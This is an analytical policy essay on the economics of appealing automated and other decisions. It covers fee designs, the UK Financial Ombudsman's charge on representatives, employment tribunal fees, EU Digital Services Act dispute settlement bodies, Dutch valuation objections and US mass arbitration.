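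Automatic review reaches wrongly refused people who never appeal. A regulator could require a second look at every refusal in a category where appeals nearly always succeed, such as nursing facility care. Patients there can't easily wait for an appeal, since a refusal of care after a hospital stay delays that care by five or six days on average. The review is worth its cost if uncontested refusals are wrong nearly as often as contested ones, which a small random audit could check first.

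### The cost of protecting people who don't appeal

In Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, the insurers' trade group, AHIP, says that the inspector general's reports ignored missing paperwork and well-documented concerns about the cost and quality of post-acute care. Prior authorisation can save money. Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring it for regular non-emergency ambulance trips. The present appeals system is also affordable partly because so few people use it. If patients appealed against all 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals, insurers would have almost nine times as many appeals to review.

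Group correction also lets some guilty people off. Michigan's employers often didn't supply weekly wages, so some claimants who had hidden their earnings will have escaped a penalty. Two of the five people who brought the federal case later signed agreements admitting fraud, although both were in bankruptcy and may have wanted to settle. But a penalty of four times the debt is hard to defend when the only evidence of intent is an unanswered email.

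Continuing to pay benefits during an appeal also costs money. Suppose that 100 people appeal after an agency stops payments of £400 a month, that an appeal takes six months and that 40 of them win. If payments continue, the 60 who lose each receive £2,400 to which they had no right, or £144,000 in total. If the agency recovers half of it, the protection costs £72,000, or £1,800 for each of the 40 who would otherwise have gone six months without the £2,400 they were owed. That is a reasonable price for protecting somebody who has no savings. But people with no case can also get six months of payments by appealing, so weak appeals will rise, and they will rise further if AI writes them.

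Justice Hugo Black raised a related worry in his dissent from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 ruling on welfare hearings. He argued that if governments found it hard to remove people from the rolls, they would take longer to add anyone. The objection is much weaker when the agency is collecting an old debt, as in Michigan and Australia. An agency that waits for the appeal and wins can still collect the money afterwards, so it loses only some time and the debts of people who can no longer pay.

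## Should people who appeal, or their representatives, pay a fee?

If writing an appeal takes almost no time or money, a fee can discourage people with weak cases, as the time and expense of writing one used to. It can also give wronged people one more reason to give up. Which effect is larger depends on who pays, how much, and whether winners get the money back.

### Four ways to charge

A flat fee is the same whether the appeal succeeds or fails. A refundable fee is returned to anyone who wins. Under a loser-pays rule, the person appealing pays nothing at first but covers some of the other side's or the reviewer's costs if the appeal fails. The last option is to charge only representatives, so people who appeal by themselves pay nothing.

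The seller in the earlier example has a marketplace account worth £500 to her. An appeal is worth £450 to her if the ban was wrong and £25 if it was right. The table shows what wrongly and rightly banned sellers like her would pay on average if they appealed without a representative.

| | Wrongly banned (90% chance) | Rightly banned (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £50 | £50 | £50 |
| £50, refunded on success | £5 | £47.50 |
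| Loser pays £300 of costs | £30 | £285 |
| Fee for representatives only | £0 | £0 |

The first three deter the rightly banned seller and leave the wrongly banned one with good reason to appeal. They differ more when less is at stake. If the account is worth only £40, an appeal is worth £36 to a wrongly banned seller. She won't pay a flat £50 fee for that, but she will pay a £50 fee that is refunded if she wins. In general, a person appeals when *pB* > *c* + *F* if the fee *F* is flat, and when *pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*F* if it is refundable. The refund makes appealing much cheaper for people who are likely to win, but hardly any cheaper for the rest.

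That works only if people know how strong their case is. A seller who gets no reasons for her ban might put her chances at 50%. She then expects the refundable £50 fee to cost her £25 on average, which is more than the £20 the appeal seems to be worth, so she gives up even though she would probably have won. She would also have to find the £50 and do without it until the decision.

A loser-pays rule doesn't require any cash at the start, but the risk of a £300 bill frightens somebody with £200 in the bank much more than you would expect from the average cost of £30. Charging representatives instead spares appellants both the upfront payment and the risk of a large bill, because the fee falls on businesses that can judge a case from experience and spread the risk over many clients. It doesn't deter people who send hopeless appeals themselves.

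### The British ombudsman's fee

The best evidence on fees for representatives comes from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes between consumers and financial firms. People complain to it about lending decisions, for example, and about fraud markers that cause other banks to turn them away. Firms use software to make some of these decisions, but the ombudsman doesn't count those separately, so the results below cover both human and automated decisions.

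Consumers pay nothing to bring a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Until April 2025, representatives paid nothing either, although they could keep up to 30% of what a client won. The financial firm pays a case fee, which was £650 at the time. According to the Service's *Charging claims management companies and other professional representatives*, representatives brought about 47% of complaints between April and December 2024, up from 21% a year earlier. Only 25% of their cases succeeded, compared with 40% of those consumers brought themselves. Of the 15 busiest representatives in 2023, only two did better than consumers acting alone.

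From 1 April 2025, a representative paid £250 for each case after the first ten in a financial year and got £175 back if the complaint succeeded. Charities, relatives, friends and lawyers working for free were exempt. The ombudsman based the fee on its own estimated costs per case, which were about £75 for taking in the case and £175 for expanding quickly when cases arrive in bulk. The full £250 covered about a third of the £710 that an extra case cost the ombudsman.

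If the complaint failed, the ombudsman kept the whole £250 and took £175 off the financial firm's fee. It received £725 in total whoever won, so it had no financial reason to favour either side. A reviewer that kept more money when it rejected an appeal would have a reason to reject more of them.

A refund also requires a definition of success. The ombudsman counts as a success any outcome better for the consumer than the firm's last answer. In one of its examples, an insurer has offered £200 for inconvenience and the investigator raises this to £300, so the representative gets the refund. In another, a bank has offered to correct a man's credit file and pay him £300. He accepts during the investigation, which counts as a withdrawal, and his solicitor loses the £175. The rule gives the solicitor a small reason to advise against accepting a fair offer.

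### What the fee does to small claims

If *p* is the chance of success, a representative expects to pay 250 − 175*p* pounds for each case. Suppose that the firm keeps 25% of any redress, which is the money the consumer wins. It breaks even when

0.25 × *p* × redress = 250 − 175*p*,

so the redress has to be at least 1,000/*p* − 700 pounds. At a 25% chance of success, that is £3,300. At 50% it is £1,300, and at 90% it is still about £410. These figures leave out the firm's own costs. If preparing a case costs £100, the first two rise to £4,900 and £2,100.

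The fee therefore screens claims by size as well as strength. Before the fee, a firm that used AI could profit from even a tiny chance of winning £200 for a client. With the fee, the firm would turn away a client who was certain to win £200, because it would earn £50 and pay £75. It would still take a case with a 5% chance of winning £20,000, which is worth £250 to the firm and costs about £241.

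Much of the harm to small, strong claims comes from the £75 that the ombudsman keeps after a win. With a full refund, the break-even redress would drop from about £410 to £110 at a 90% chance of winning, but only from £3,300 to £3,000 at a 25% chance. The ombudsman would have to recover the £75 elsewhere, but the fee would be much better at deterring weak claims without also deterring small ones.

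Representatives can't easily pass the cost on to clients. Regulators cap what representatives may charge a winning client, the caps include the ombudsman's fee, and many firms already charge the maximum. This protects clients from higher bills, but it also stops firms from taking small cases for a larger share.

### The first year

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* compares the year before the fee with the year after. Its main figures exclude complaints about car finance commission.

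| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| All other complaints | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Represented complaints that succeeded | 25% | 37%* |
| Direct complaints that succeeded | 35% | 30%* |
| Represented complaints abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Represented complaints withdrawn | 14% | 9% |
| Represented complaints still open in May 2026 | 2% | 38% |

*April to December 2025 only.

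The number of represented cases fell by about 78,000, or 92%. Only 43 firms paid anything, and another 443 stayed within their ten free cases. The ombudsman collected £694,700, which is tiny compared with its budget of more than £250 million, so the fee mattered much more as a deterrent than as a source of income.

The success rate of cases brought by representatives rose, as we would expect if the fee made them screen cases first. The success rate of direct complaints fell over the same period. The comparison is rough, but it makes it less likely that the ombudsman had simply become more generous to everybody. The fall in abandoned cases is also convincing evidence of screening. Representatives had been sending in cases that they or their clients then dropped, sometimes as soon as the ombudsman asked a question, and they stopped doing this when each case cost £250.

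The improvement in withdrawals is less clear, because more than a third of the new cases are still open and some of those clients may yet withdraw. Among closed cases, the share withdrawn was 14% in both years. The 37% success rate could also change, because quick cases close first and may differ from slow ones.

Car finance is a more complicated confounder. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had paused the handling of commission complaints while it designed a compensation scheme. The table excludes those cases, so the pause can't directly account for the missing 78,000. But it could have led claims firms to cut staff or wait for the scheme, and it certainly affects the ombudsman's headline totals. The ombudsman received 400 car finance commission complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 14,400 a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making "fewer but better"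 complaints to FOS* (2026).

The year before the fee was also unusual. Representatives knew the charge was coming and had good reason to file early, so some of the complaints missing from 2025/26 had probably been filed a few months sooner. In the years before that surge, representatives brought about 40,000 complaints a year, a fifth of the roughly 200,000 total. Compared with those years, the fall is about 33,000 rather than 78,000, though the older figure includes car finance.

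### How many good cases disappeared?

A rising success rate is good for reviewers' workload, but it doesn't show how many justified complaints the fee stopped. The ombudsman's figures allow a rough estimate. In 2024/25 it decided about 63% of represented cases, and if 25% of those succeeded, about 13,400 consumers got a better outcome. If the open cases from 2025/26 turn out like the closed ones, the number for that year will be about 2,100.

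Cases fell by 78,100 and successes by about 11,300, or one for every seven fewer cases. The fee did raise the success rate for all represented cases, which roughly doubled from 16% to 30%. But the fall in successes was more than five times the number of successes that remained.

Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much redress the lost successes would have brought. The missing complaints would have cost about £55 million to handle at £710 each, or £4,900 for each one that would have succeeded. The true figure is lower, because a case abandoned after a week costs less than average. Many claims are for less than £4,900, so the saving may well have exceeded the lost redress. But the saving goes mostly to the ombudsman and the financial firms that fund it, while consumers bear the loss. The saving also hasn't shown up in the accounts yet. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our 2026/27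 Plans and Budget* forecast that the variable cost of casework would rise from £149 million to £167 million in 2025/26, with about 92,900 paused car-finance cases still waiting.

The loss would matter much less if former clients had complained on their own. Direct complaints rose by 14%, or almost 22,000, but their success rate fell, so the number that succeeded probably stayed at around 43,000 to 45,000. It therefore doesn't look as if 11,000 strong cases moved from representatives to direct complaints. Some consumers may have settled with the firm instead, although the representatives who answered the ombudsman's survey disagreed about whether firms were settling more.

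Lending complaints involve the decisions closest to those that software makes. Complaints about unaffordable or irresponsible lending, from all sources, fell from 13,200 in the last quarter of 2024 to 4,800 a year later. In these complaints, borrowers say the lender should have refused them. A borrower who can't keep up with the payments may not realise the lender did anything wrong until a claims firm's advert suggests it. If the firm stops advertising, the borrower is likely to remain unaware of the lender's mistake.

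### The representatives' objections

Claims firms and lawyers said the fee mainly deters low-value complaints and leaves vulnerable people without help. They told the ombudsman that they had become more cautious and often dropped smaller cases, as expected from the break-even sums. They also complained about cash flow, because a firm with 1,000 cases had to pay almost £250,000 at the start and might wait months for its refunds. Some blamed their low success rates on financial firms, which they said withheld information needed to build a case.

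The Financial Ombudsman Service concluded that its evidence "does not suggest a reduction in access to justice", but some of that evidence is weak. Surveys before and after the fee found little change in the demographic profile of its users, but the surveys counted anyone who had ever complained to the ombudsman, so most of the answers must concern complaints from earlier years. The ombudsman also recorded more customers as vulnerable, up from 32,000 to 52,900, but it had just trained more than 2,000 staff to recognise them.

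Two older surveys give conflicting evidence on whether people would complain without a professional representative. In a 2024 survey commissioned by the ombudsman, just 1% of respondents said they would be much less likely to complain if they couldn't have one. In a 2022 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, at least 60% of people over 25 who had used a claims firm said they wouldn't have felt confident enough to claim without one. The second result is more relevant because its respondents had used such a firm. Still, people who lack the confidence to write a complaint can now ask a chatbot for help, so the figure may be lower today.

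Financial firms wanted a higher fee, equal to the one they pay. They also reported no similar fall in the complaints that reach them first, as would be expected when the charge applies only to cases that go on to the ombudsman. A claims firm can still send a lender 10,000 AI-written complaints for free and pay only for the rejected ones it takes to the ombudsman.

### The changes of April 2026

The ombudsman kept the fee but changed how representatives pay it. They now pay £260 for a failed case and £80 for a successful one, so the break-even points have barely changed. Most representatives pay only when a case closes, instead of up front, but those expecting more than 300 cases a year pay quarterly in advance.

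An allowance of £2,000 in fees replaces the ten free cases. It would cover 25 successful cases but only seven failed ones, so a careful firm gets more from it than a careless one. The allowance also helps with the problem of small claims, at least for firms that bring few of them.

Representatives have not gone back to bringing large numbers of complaints. Claims managers brought 1,800 of the 53,600 complaints that arrived between April and June 2026, or 3%, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* (2026). Even so, the total is growing. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) reports that the ombudsman had planned for 199,000 complaints in the year to March 2027 but received 110,500 in the first six months. In December it told the industry to expect 273,100 in the following year,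 according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

Possible causes of the rise include fraud and the new car-finance scheme, and organisations that responded to the ombudsman's budget consultation repeatedly mentioned AI. Whatever the cause, a fee that exempts consumers can't deter complaints that consumers submit without a representative. The ombudsman is relying on other filters for those. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) describes a new registration stage, which checks that a complaint is ready before an investigation starts, and new powers to dismiss certain cases.

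### Employment tribunals: charging the claimant

Britain has also tried charging the individual, with much worse results. From July 2013, a worker who took an employer to an employment tribunal had to pay a total of £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. Part was due at the start and the rest before the hearing. People had made nearly all the disputed decisions, but a dismissed worker, like someone contesting an automated decision, has little money and no experience of the process.

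Claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. The fee wasn't the only cause. In 2012 the government had doubled the time most employees must work before they can claim unfair dismissal, and from 2014 claimants had to contact a conciliation service first. But neither change can explain why claims fell so suddenly after the fees began.

The Supreme Court noted in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) that the success rate of claims was consistently lower after the fees came in than before. If the fee had mainly deterred weak claims, the rate should have risen. One possible reason it fell is that some employers waited to see whether the worker would pay for a hearing before they offered to settle. Workers whose strong claims would once have settled early may then have given up.

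A claims firm at the ombudsman has seen thousands of similar cases and can drop the worst ones, whereas most workers go to a tribunal once in their lives. Whether they pay a £1,200 fee depends largely on whether they can afford it. A tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee, but a 2013 government survey found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award, even after trying to enforce it. Because the refund depended on the employer's willingness to pay, it was worth much less than a credit from the ombudsman.

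The court unanimously struck the fees down in July 2017, mainly because they created a real risk of denying people access to justice, which Parliament had not authorised. The judges reasoned that a fee isn't affordable if a household on a low or middle income can pay it only by giving up ordinary and reasonable spending. Even an affordable fee can make a claim pointless, since no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 unless almost sure of winning and getting paid. The court also found that the higher fee for discrimination claims was discriminatory, because women brought a larger share of them.

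The judges also rejected the idea that only the parties benefit from a tribunal. Rulings clarify the law for everyone, and employers behave better when they know workers can enforce their rights. A fee that reflects only *B*, the claim's worth to the claimant, will therefore deter some cases with a much larger *V*.

The government had to refund the fees. In 2024 it proposed a flat £55 instead, but it lost office without introducing it.

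### Waivers and free reviews

The tribunal fees had a waiver for people on low incomes, but many who needed it did not qualify. A claimant under 61 with £3,000 in savings normally got no help, however little they earned. Someone who has just lost a job may need those savings for rent.

Applying for a waiver also takes time. If a form about income and savings takes an hour and the appeal itself takes ten minutes with AI, the form is the main burden, and only poor people have to fill it in. A benefits agency could avoid this by automatically waiving the fee for anyone in its own records. A lender would have to ask for proof, such as a letter confirming that the applicant receives benefits. Exempting all consumers, as the ombudsman does, is simpler still. The ombudsman may reduce a representative's fee in exceptional circumstances, but ordinary business difficulties don't count.

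A fee waiver can't both protect people and limit how many appeals they send. In a welfare system almost everyone would qualify for the waiver, so the agency would collect the fee from a small minority and still review nearly as many appeals as before.

This is one practical reason welfare appeals are usually free. German law exempts benefit claimants from social court fees, so the charge that state ministers are considering for urgent applications would require a change in the law. In *Ortwein v. Schwab* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution allowed Oregon to charge welfare recipients $25 to challenge a benefit cut in court. The majority relied partly on the claimants having already had a free hearing before the agency.

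The same distinction suits automated decisions. EU law already makes the first human review free in most cases. A modest refundable fee could still apply at a later stage, when the person has received reasons from a human and can better judge their chances. Ireland's information commissioner similarly charges €50 for an outside review.

### Paying to reach a human

Social media companies have introduced something like an appeal fee. Meta Verified, a subscription for Facebook and Instagram users that cost about $12 to $15 a month when it launched in 2023, includes access to support from a person. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch and others reported on waves of account bans that users blamed on faulty moderation software. Some of those users had subscribed in the hope of reaching a person, and some said they still got no useful help. These are individual reports, so they can't show how often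 paying works.

A subscription has the same weaknesses as a flat fee when used to filter appeals. A bakery that takes its orders through Instagram will readily pay $15, but so will a scammer who makes hundreds of dollars from each account. A teenager who has lost ten years of photos may have no bank card. Someone whose only account is banned may also need to open another one to subscribe, which could break the platform's rules.

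More seriously, the money goes to the company that made the mistake. Each wrongful ban creates a potential customer, and a slow free appeal makes the paid route more attractive. There's no evidence that Meta bans people to sell subscriptions, and the damage to its reputation would probably cost more than it earned. But a manager choosing between improving free appeals and improving paid support has a financial reason to favor paid support. In the EU, the platform has to offer a proper free complaint process anyway. Elsewhere, requiring platforms to refund the subscription whenever they reverse a ban would remove most of the incentive, and would cost them very little if wrongful bans are as rare as they say.

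## What happens when the decision-maker pays for each appeal?

When a banned user buys a subscription to reach a human, the company that banned her makes money. Charging the company for each dispute reverses the incentive, because bad decisions then cost it money. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) makes this argument about platforms. Platforms risk a fine or a lawsuit if they leave illegal material up, but usually lose nothing if they remove a lawful post. Even a small charge for wrongful removals would give platforms a reason to look for them.

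In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested the idea in a laboratory game. One player acted as a platform, which received a notice about a creator's content and had little time to decide whether to remove it. The creator could pay to object, but only one objection in four got the platform to reconsider. Another version added an outside reviewer. As Fiala and Husovec (2018) describe the design, either the creator or the platform paid for the review, depending on the outcome.

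With the outside reviewer, more final decisions were correct, and the players' combined profits didn't fall. But the platform players became more accurate only in fairly easy cases. Most of the improvement came from creators who complained, so the fee did more to correct mistakes than to prevent them. A real platform might prevent more mistakes because it can fix its software, or fewer because the fee is tiny compared with its revenue.

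The effect depends a lot on when the charge applies. In the earlier example, a company makes a million adverse decisions, 50,000 of them wrong. Once appealing becomes easy, 60% of wronged people and 20% of everyone else appeal, and reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong decisions they review and 5% of the right ones. Suppose an outside body does the reviews and charges the company £100.

| | £100 for every appeal | £100 only if the appeal succeeds |
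|---|---|---|
| Expected charge for a wrong decision | £60 | £54 |
| Expected charge for a right decision | £20 | £1 |
| **Total bill** | **£22 million** | **£3.65 million** |

Both versions give the company about the same reason to avoid wrong decisions. Under the flat charge, the company also pays when someone appeals a correct decision, so a lender could cut its bill by approving people it should refuse. The flat charge also gives power to anyone who can file appeals in bulk, since 1,000 hopeless appeals cost the company £100,000 whatever the reviewers decide.

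Charging the decision-maker only for appeals it loses avoids most of this, but someone else then has to pay for the other reviews. If the fee goes directly to the reviewer, the reviewer would also earn more by overturning more decisions.

### Outside review under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the largest attempt so far to make platforms pay for appeals. It lets people take a platform's decision to an independent dispute settlement body, whether or not they have used the platform's own appeal process. People who reported someone else's post can also do this if the platform left the post up.

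A national regulator certifies each dispute settlement body for up to five years and can withdraw the certificate. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a body must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, work quickly and publish fair rules. It can't link its reviewers' pay to the outcome. Users choose among the bodies that cover their platform and language. The bodies' joint position paper, ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), lists ten bodies.

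Independence can be hard to establish. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, started with a grant from a trust that Meta had set up for its Oversight Board, and the centre's three founding directors were trustees of that trust. Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) explains why the Irish regulator was satisfied that the centre was independent. Meta had given up control of the trust's money, nobody could renew or revoke the grant, and three directors without such ties later joined the board. The regulator also checked that the fees charged to platforms didn't exceed the centre's costs.

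Each body sets its own fees. The table takes an Italian body's fees from ADR Center's *Service Fees* and an Austrian body's from the RTR (2026) fee rules. For Appeals Centre Europe, it lists the launch prices reported in heise online's *Social media*.

| Body | What the platform pays | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| ADR Center | Nothing if the case is inadmissible; €250 if it ends before a decision; €500 for a standard decision; up to €1,500 for a complex one | Nothing |
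| RTR, from April 2026 | €51.69 for a full reply within 14 days, rising to €465.21 after 45 days; €310.14 extra for an empty or late reply | Nothing, or €51.69 for clear bad faith |
| Appeals Centre Europe, at launch in 2024 | €95, or €90 if the platform won | €5, refunded on success |

Appeals Centre Europe originally presented its €5 fee as a way to prevent abuse, but it no longer charges users to submit a dispute. Under Article 21, a user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the dispute body finds that the user "manifestly acted in bad faith". In the laboratory game, by contrast, creators had to weigh the cost of losing.

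But the platform pays nearly the same whether its decision was right or wrong. At the Appeals Centre's launch prices, it paid €5 less if it was right. ADR Center charges it the same fee for a standard decision whoever wins. Both pricing schemes are close to the flat charge in the earlier table and have the same weaknesses.

The discounts do create some better incentives. ADR Center's €250 rate gives a platform a reason to review a complaint again before anyone rules on it. It also gives the platform a reason to restore a post it was right to remove, if restoring it would cost the business less than €250. RTR's fees reward a prompt, full answer. A full reply within two weeks costs the platform about €52, while one that arrives after 45 days and misses RTR's deadline costs about €775.

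The review body's decisions aren't binding. A platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it can pay for the review, lose, and still leave the account closed.

### A year of decisions at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*, and 12,400 were eligible. It made about 10,200 decisions, with an average wait of 65 days. In 72% of these decisions, the platform never sent the content, so the centre made a "default decision" in the user's favour without reviewing it.

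| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account restored | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Their own content restored | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Somebody else's content removed | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| **All disputes** | **12,400** | **about 2,900** | **59%** |

Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as wins. But the centre had seen the content in only 28% of its decisions, so the 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to answer. The 59% is more informative about moderation, but it isn't an error rate either, partly because platforms had some control over which decisions the centre could check.

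Most of the reviewed cases weren't appeals in the sense used here, because the users were complaining about other people's posts. When people contested a decision about their own content or account, they won just under half of the cases the centre could review. Still, handling both kinds of dispute in one system has the advantage that a platform pays fees whether it removes too much or too little, whereas a lender hears only from the people it refuses.

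Suspended users had the most at stake, but the centre could review fewer than 3% of their eligible cases. Meta sent it content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes. The centre says that some platforms claim they can't find the content, and that others send something useless, such as the text of the user's profile. Every week it hears from frustrated users who have won by default but are still locked out.

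The fee is too small to change this by itself. At the launch price, the whole year's decisions would have cost the platforms about €1 million in total. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that 30% of them were overturned. The centre therefore received roughly one dispute for every 3,400 decisions contested in a year. Building a system to retrieve old posts on request could easily cost a platform more than losing by default, although the platform would also find some of its own mistakes.

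### Why TikTok and Meta responded so differently

User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, checks what platforms do after it decides a dispute. Eder, Russo and colleagues report its figures in an article in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. The settlement bodies are generally reporting on their own work, and their income depends on a steady supply of disputes.

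User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. Somebody has to read each case before rejecting it. At ADR Center, the platform pays nothing for inadmissible cases, so a flood of them would strain the settlement body rather than the decision-maker.

In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform reversed its decision as soon as it saw the user's explanation. This is the cheapest kind of correction, but while one platform settled more than half of its cases this way, another settled only about 2%.

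Compliance with the body's decisions varied just as much. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform didn't have to change anything. By a stricter measure, complainants got what they wanted, through an early reversal or a decision that the platform carried out, 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

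All three faced the same law and the same settlement body. Differences in the mix of cases may explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain one this large, so a company's policy towards outside review probably matters more than the charge. Similarly, the Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech complaints from three civil society groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

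There is little outside evidence to check these reports against. The campaign group HateAid tested the system between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies in how very large platforms apply the new rules (*Rights without reach*, 2025). The test covered 301 reports of posts that HateAid's lawyers considered probably illegal, 134 internal complaints and 50 cases before four settlement bodies. HateAid treats the results as qualitative patterns, which is sensible with so few cases.

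### The platforms' replies

Platforms' most common objection is that a case falls outside the law. Article 21 covers decisions about information that users provide, and platforms argue that many suspensions are about behaviour instead. The settlement bodies accept this argument when the suspension was for phishing or for running many accounts to inflate engagement figures, but not when a user loses her account because of several posts, since the platform judged each post separately. ODS Network says the argument has kept thousands of cases out of the system.

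The bodies are right about repeated posts, but some suspensions don't depend on any post, as the platforms argue. A settlement body can tell which kind of case it has only if the platform provides the facts. The two refusal letters that the bodies quote don't identify any post. One cites only "account integrity and authenticity" policies, and the other cites rules against impersonation. In both, the platform says it expects the case to be closed.

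YouTube gave a different reason, privacy, for withholding content from the Appeals Centre. It sent none during the centre's first ten months, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. A YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data" (*Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes*). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement that removed this obstacle, and YouTube has begun to send content. YouTube still maintains that the law doesn't cover comments under its videos.

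Some platforms reverse a decision after a settlement body contacts them, then say there is no longer a dispute and refuse to pay for the work the body has already done. If this became normal, settlement bodies would lose money on the cases in which the system works best.

Platforms also want to know how bodies decide which cases count as complex, which is fair because ADR Center can charge three times as much for a complex case. Bodies also have a broader conflict of interest. Users choose the body and the platform can't refuse, so a body that often sides with users could attract more of them and collect more fees. Certification and the rules on reviewers' pay are meant to prevent this, but the published overturn rates can't be used to tell whether they do.

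### Bulk filing without a prize

Organisations that file disputes in large numbers have so far had better cases than most, though free disputes at the platform's expense seem likely to attract bulk filers. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform in 68% of the disputes from the three civil society groups where it could review the content, compared with 63% for all posts that platforms had left up. In March 2026 another organisation sent hundreds of complaints about racist comments on Instagram connected to a single football match, and it won all 20 that the centre had reviewed. The settlement bodies say they see no worrying pattern of abuse in their data.

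The most likely reason is that a claims firm would have no payout to take a share of. A successful user gets a recommendation to restore or remove a post, and the platform's fee goes to the settlement body.

That could change, because Article 21 also requires platforms to repay winning users' reasonable expenses, and nobody has settled which expenses count. ODS Network wants them to include what frequent complainants spend on checking the quality of their complaints, and it has asked regulators whether legal costs count too. Better complaints would save everyone time, but a generous, fixed repayment would also give firms money to collect, as happened in the Netherlands.

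### Dutch property valuations

Dutch municipalities value every home each year for tax, largely with statistical models that compare it with recent sales. An owner can object free of charge. If the municipality lowers the value because it made a mistake, it must repay the owner's cost of professional help at a fixed national rate. In 2023 this was €296 for the written objection and another €296 for a hearing.

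Suppose the model values a home €10,000 too high and the local property tax is 0.1% of the value. The mistake costs the owner €10 a year, plus a little income tax. A firm that corrects it after a hearing collects €592. The owner would never pay that herself, but the firm works on a no-win-no-fee basis, so she has no reason to refuse. If a template cuts the cost of a case to €60, the firm needs about a 10% chance of winning to break even.

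By the early 2020s such firms were filing about half of all objections. Municipalities complained that public money was going to the firms rather than to homeowners. The firms answered that a municipality has to pay only when it got the value wrong. Both were right, but the repayment depended on the steps taken in the procedure rather than the size of the mistake. A firm could earn as much from correcting a €10,000 error as a €100,000 one, and it had a reason to ask for a hearing when a phone call would have been enough.

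The charge also gave municipalities a reason to catch mistakes early. Many now encourage owners to check details such as the floor area, or to call the valuer, before formally objecting. An owner who reports a wrong measurement this way gets it corrected sooner, without a firm collecting a fee.

Since January 2024, a law has cut the repayment to a quarter of the normal rate if the value changes, and to a tenth in other cases. The money must also go to the owner's bank account. At 2023 rates, a repayment of €592 falls to €148 if the value changes, so a firm that spends €60 on a case needs a 41% chance of winning to break even, up from 10%. That should make firms choose their cases more carefully. But if AI cuts the cost of preparing a case to €15, a 10% chance is enough again.

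Owners filed fewer objections in 2024 than in 2023, but it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to the law. Average valuations rose by roughly 17% in 2023 and by only about 3% in 2024, so fewer owners were unpleasantly surprised. A better test would compare objections from firms with those from owners acting alone, for homes with similar changes in value.

### Mass arbitration in the United States

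Many American companies require customers and workers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of suing together in court. The company usually pays most of the fees, which makes arbitration affordable for individuals. Most of these cases are new claims about pay or consumer rights, not appeals against automated decisions, but they show how a fee per case can affect the company when lawyers file thousands at once.

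In 2019 lawyers filed 6,250 claims for couriers at the delivery company DoorDash. DoorDash owed $1,900 per claim, nearly $12 million in total, before an arbitrator had considered any of them. It refused to pay, and in February 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of the couriers. In another dispute, Uber faced about 31,000 claims and a bill of around $92 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving some 75,000 claims.

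A company in this position will rationally pay up to $1,900 to settle a claim with no merit. It also has a reason to treat its workers and customers better, but the fee is the same whether the company broke the law or merely has many customers. Still, the companies had chosen this system, mainly to avoid class actions, and had offered cheap individual claims in return.

The American Arbitration Association, which administers many of these cases, changed its fees in response. Under its 2024 rules for mass consumer claims, the company pays a flat $8,125 to start a batch and the claimants pay $3,125. A "process arbitrator" can check whether the claims meet the filing requirements before most of the individual fees are due. For a batch as large as DoorDash's, the company's opening charge would be $1.30 a claim. This lower charge removes most of the initial pressure on the company to settle bad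 claims, but it also weakens the position of people with good ones.

Under a 2019 California law, a company that misses the 30-day deadline for paying its arbitration fees can lose the right to arbitrate, and the claimant can take the case to court. A platform that ignores an Article 21 body faces no consequence that immediate.

### Charging for errors and for silence

A charge is most likely to improve decisions if it is much higher when the decision-maker was wrong, and higher still when it refused to take part. A settlement body could charge a platform €50 for any admissible dispute, €300 if the platform loses and €800 if it sends no evidence. To keep the reviewer neutral, anything above the cost of the review could go into a common fund, which would also pay for rejecting inadmissible cases. RTR's new scale partly follows this approach, but its charges depend on the speed and quality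 of the platform's reply, not on who wins.

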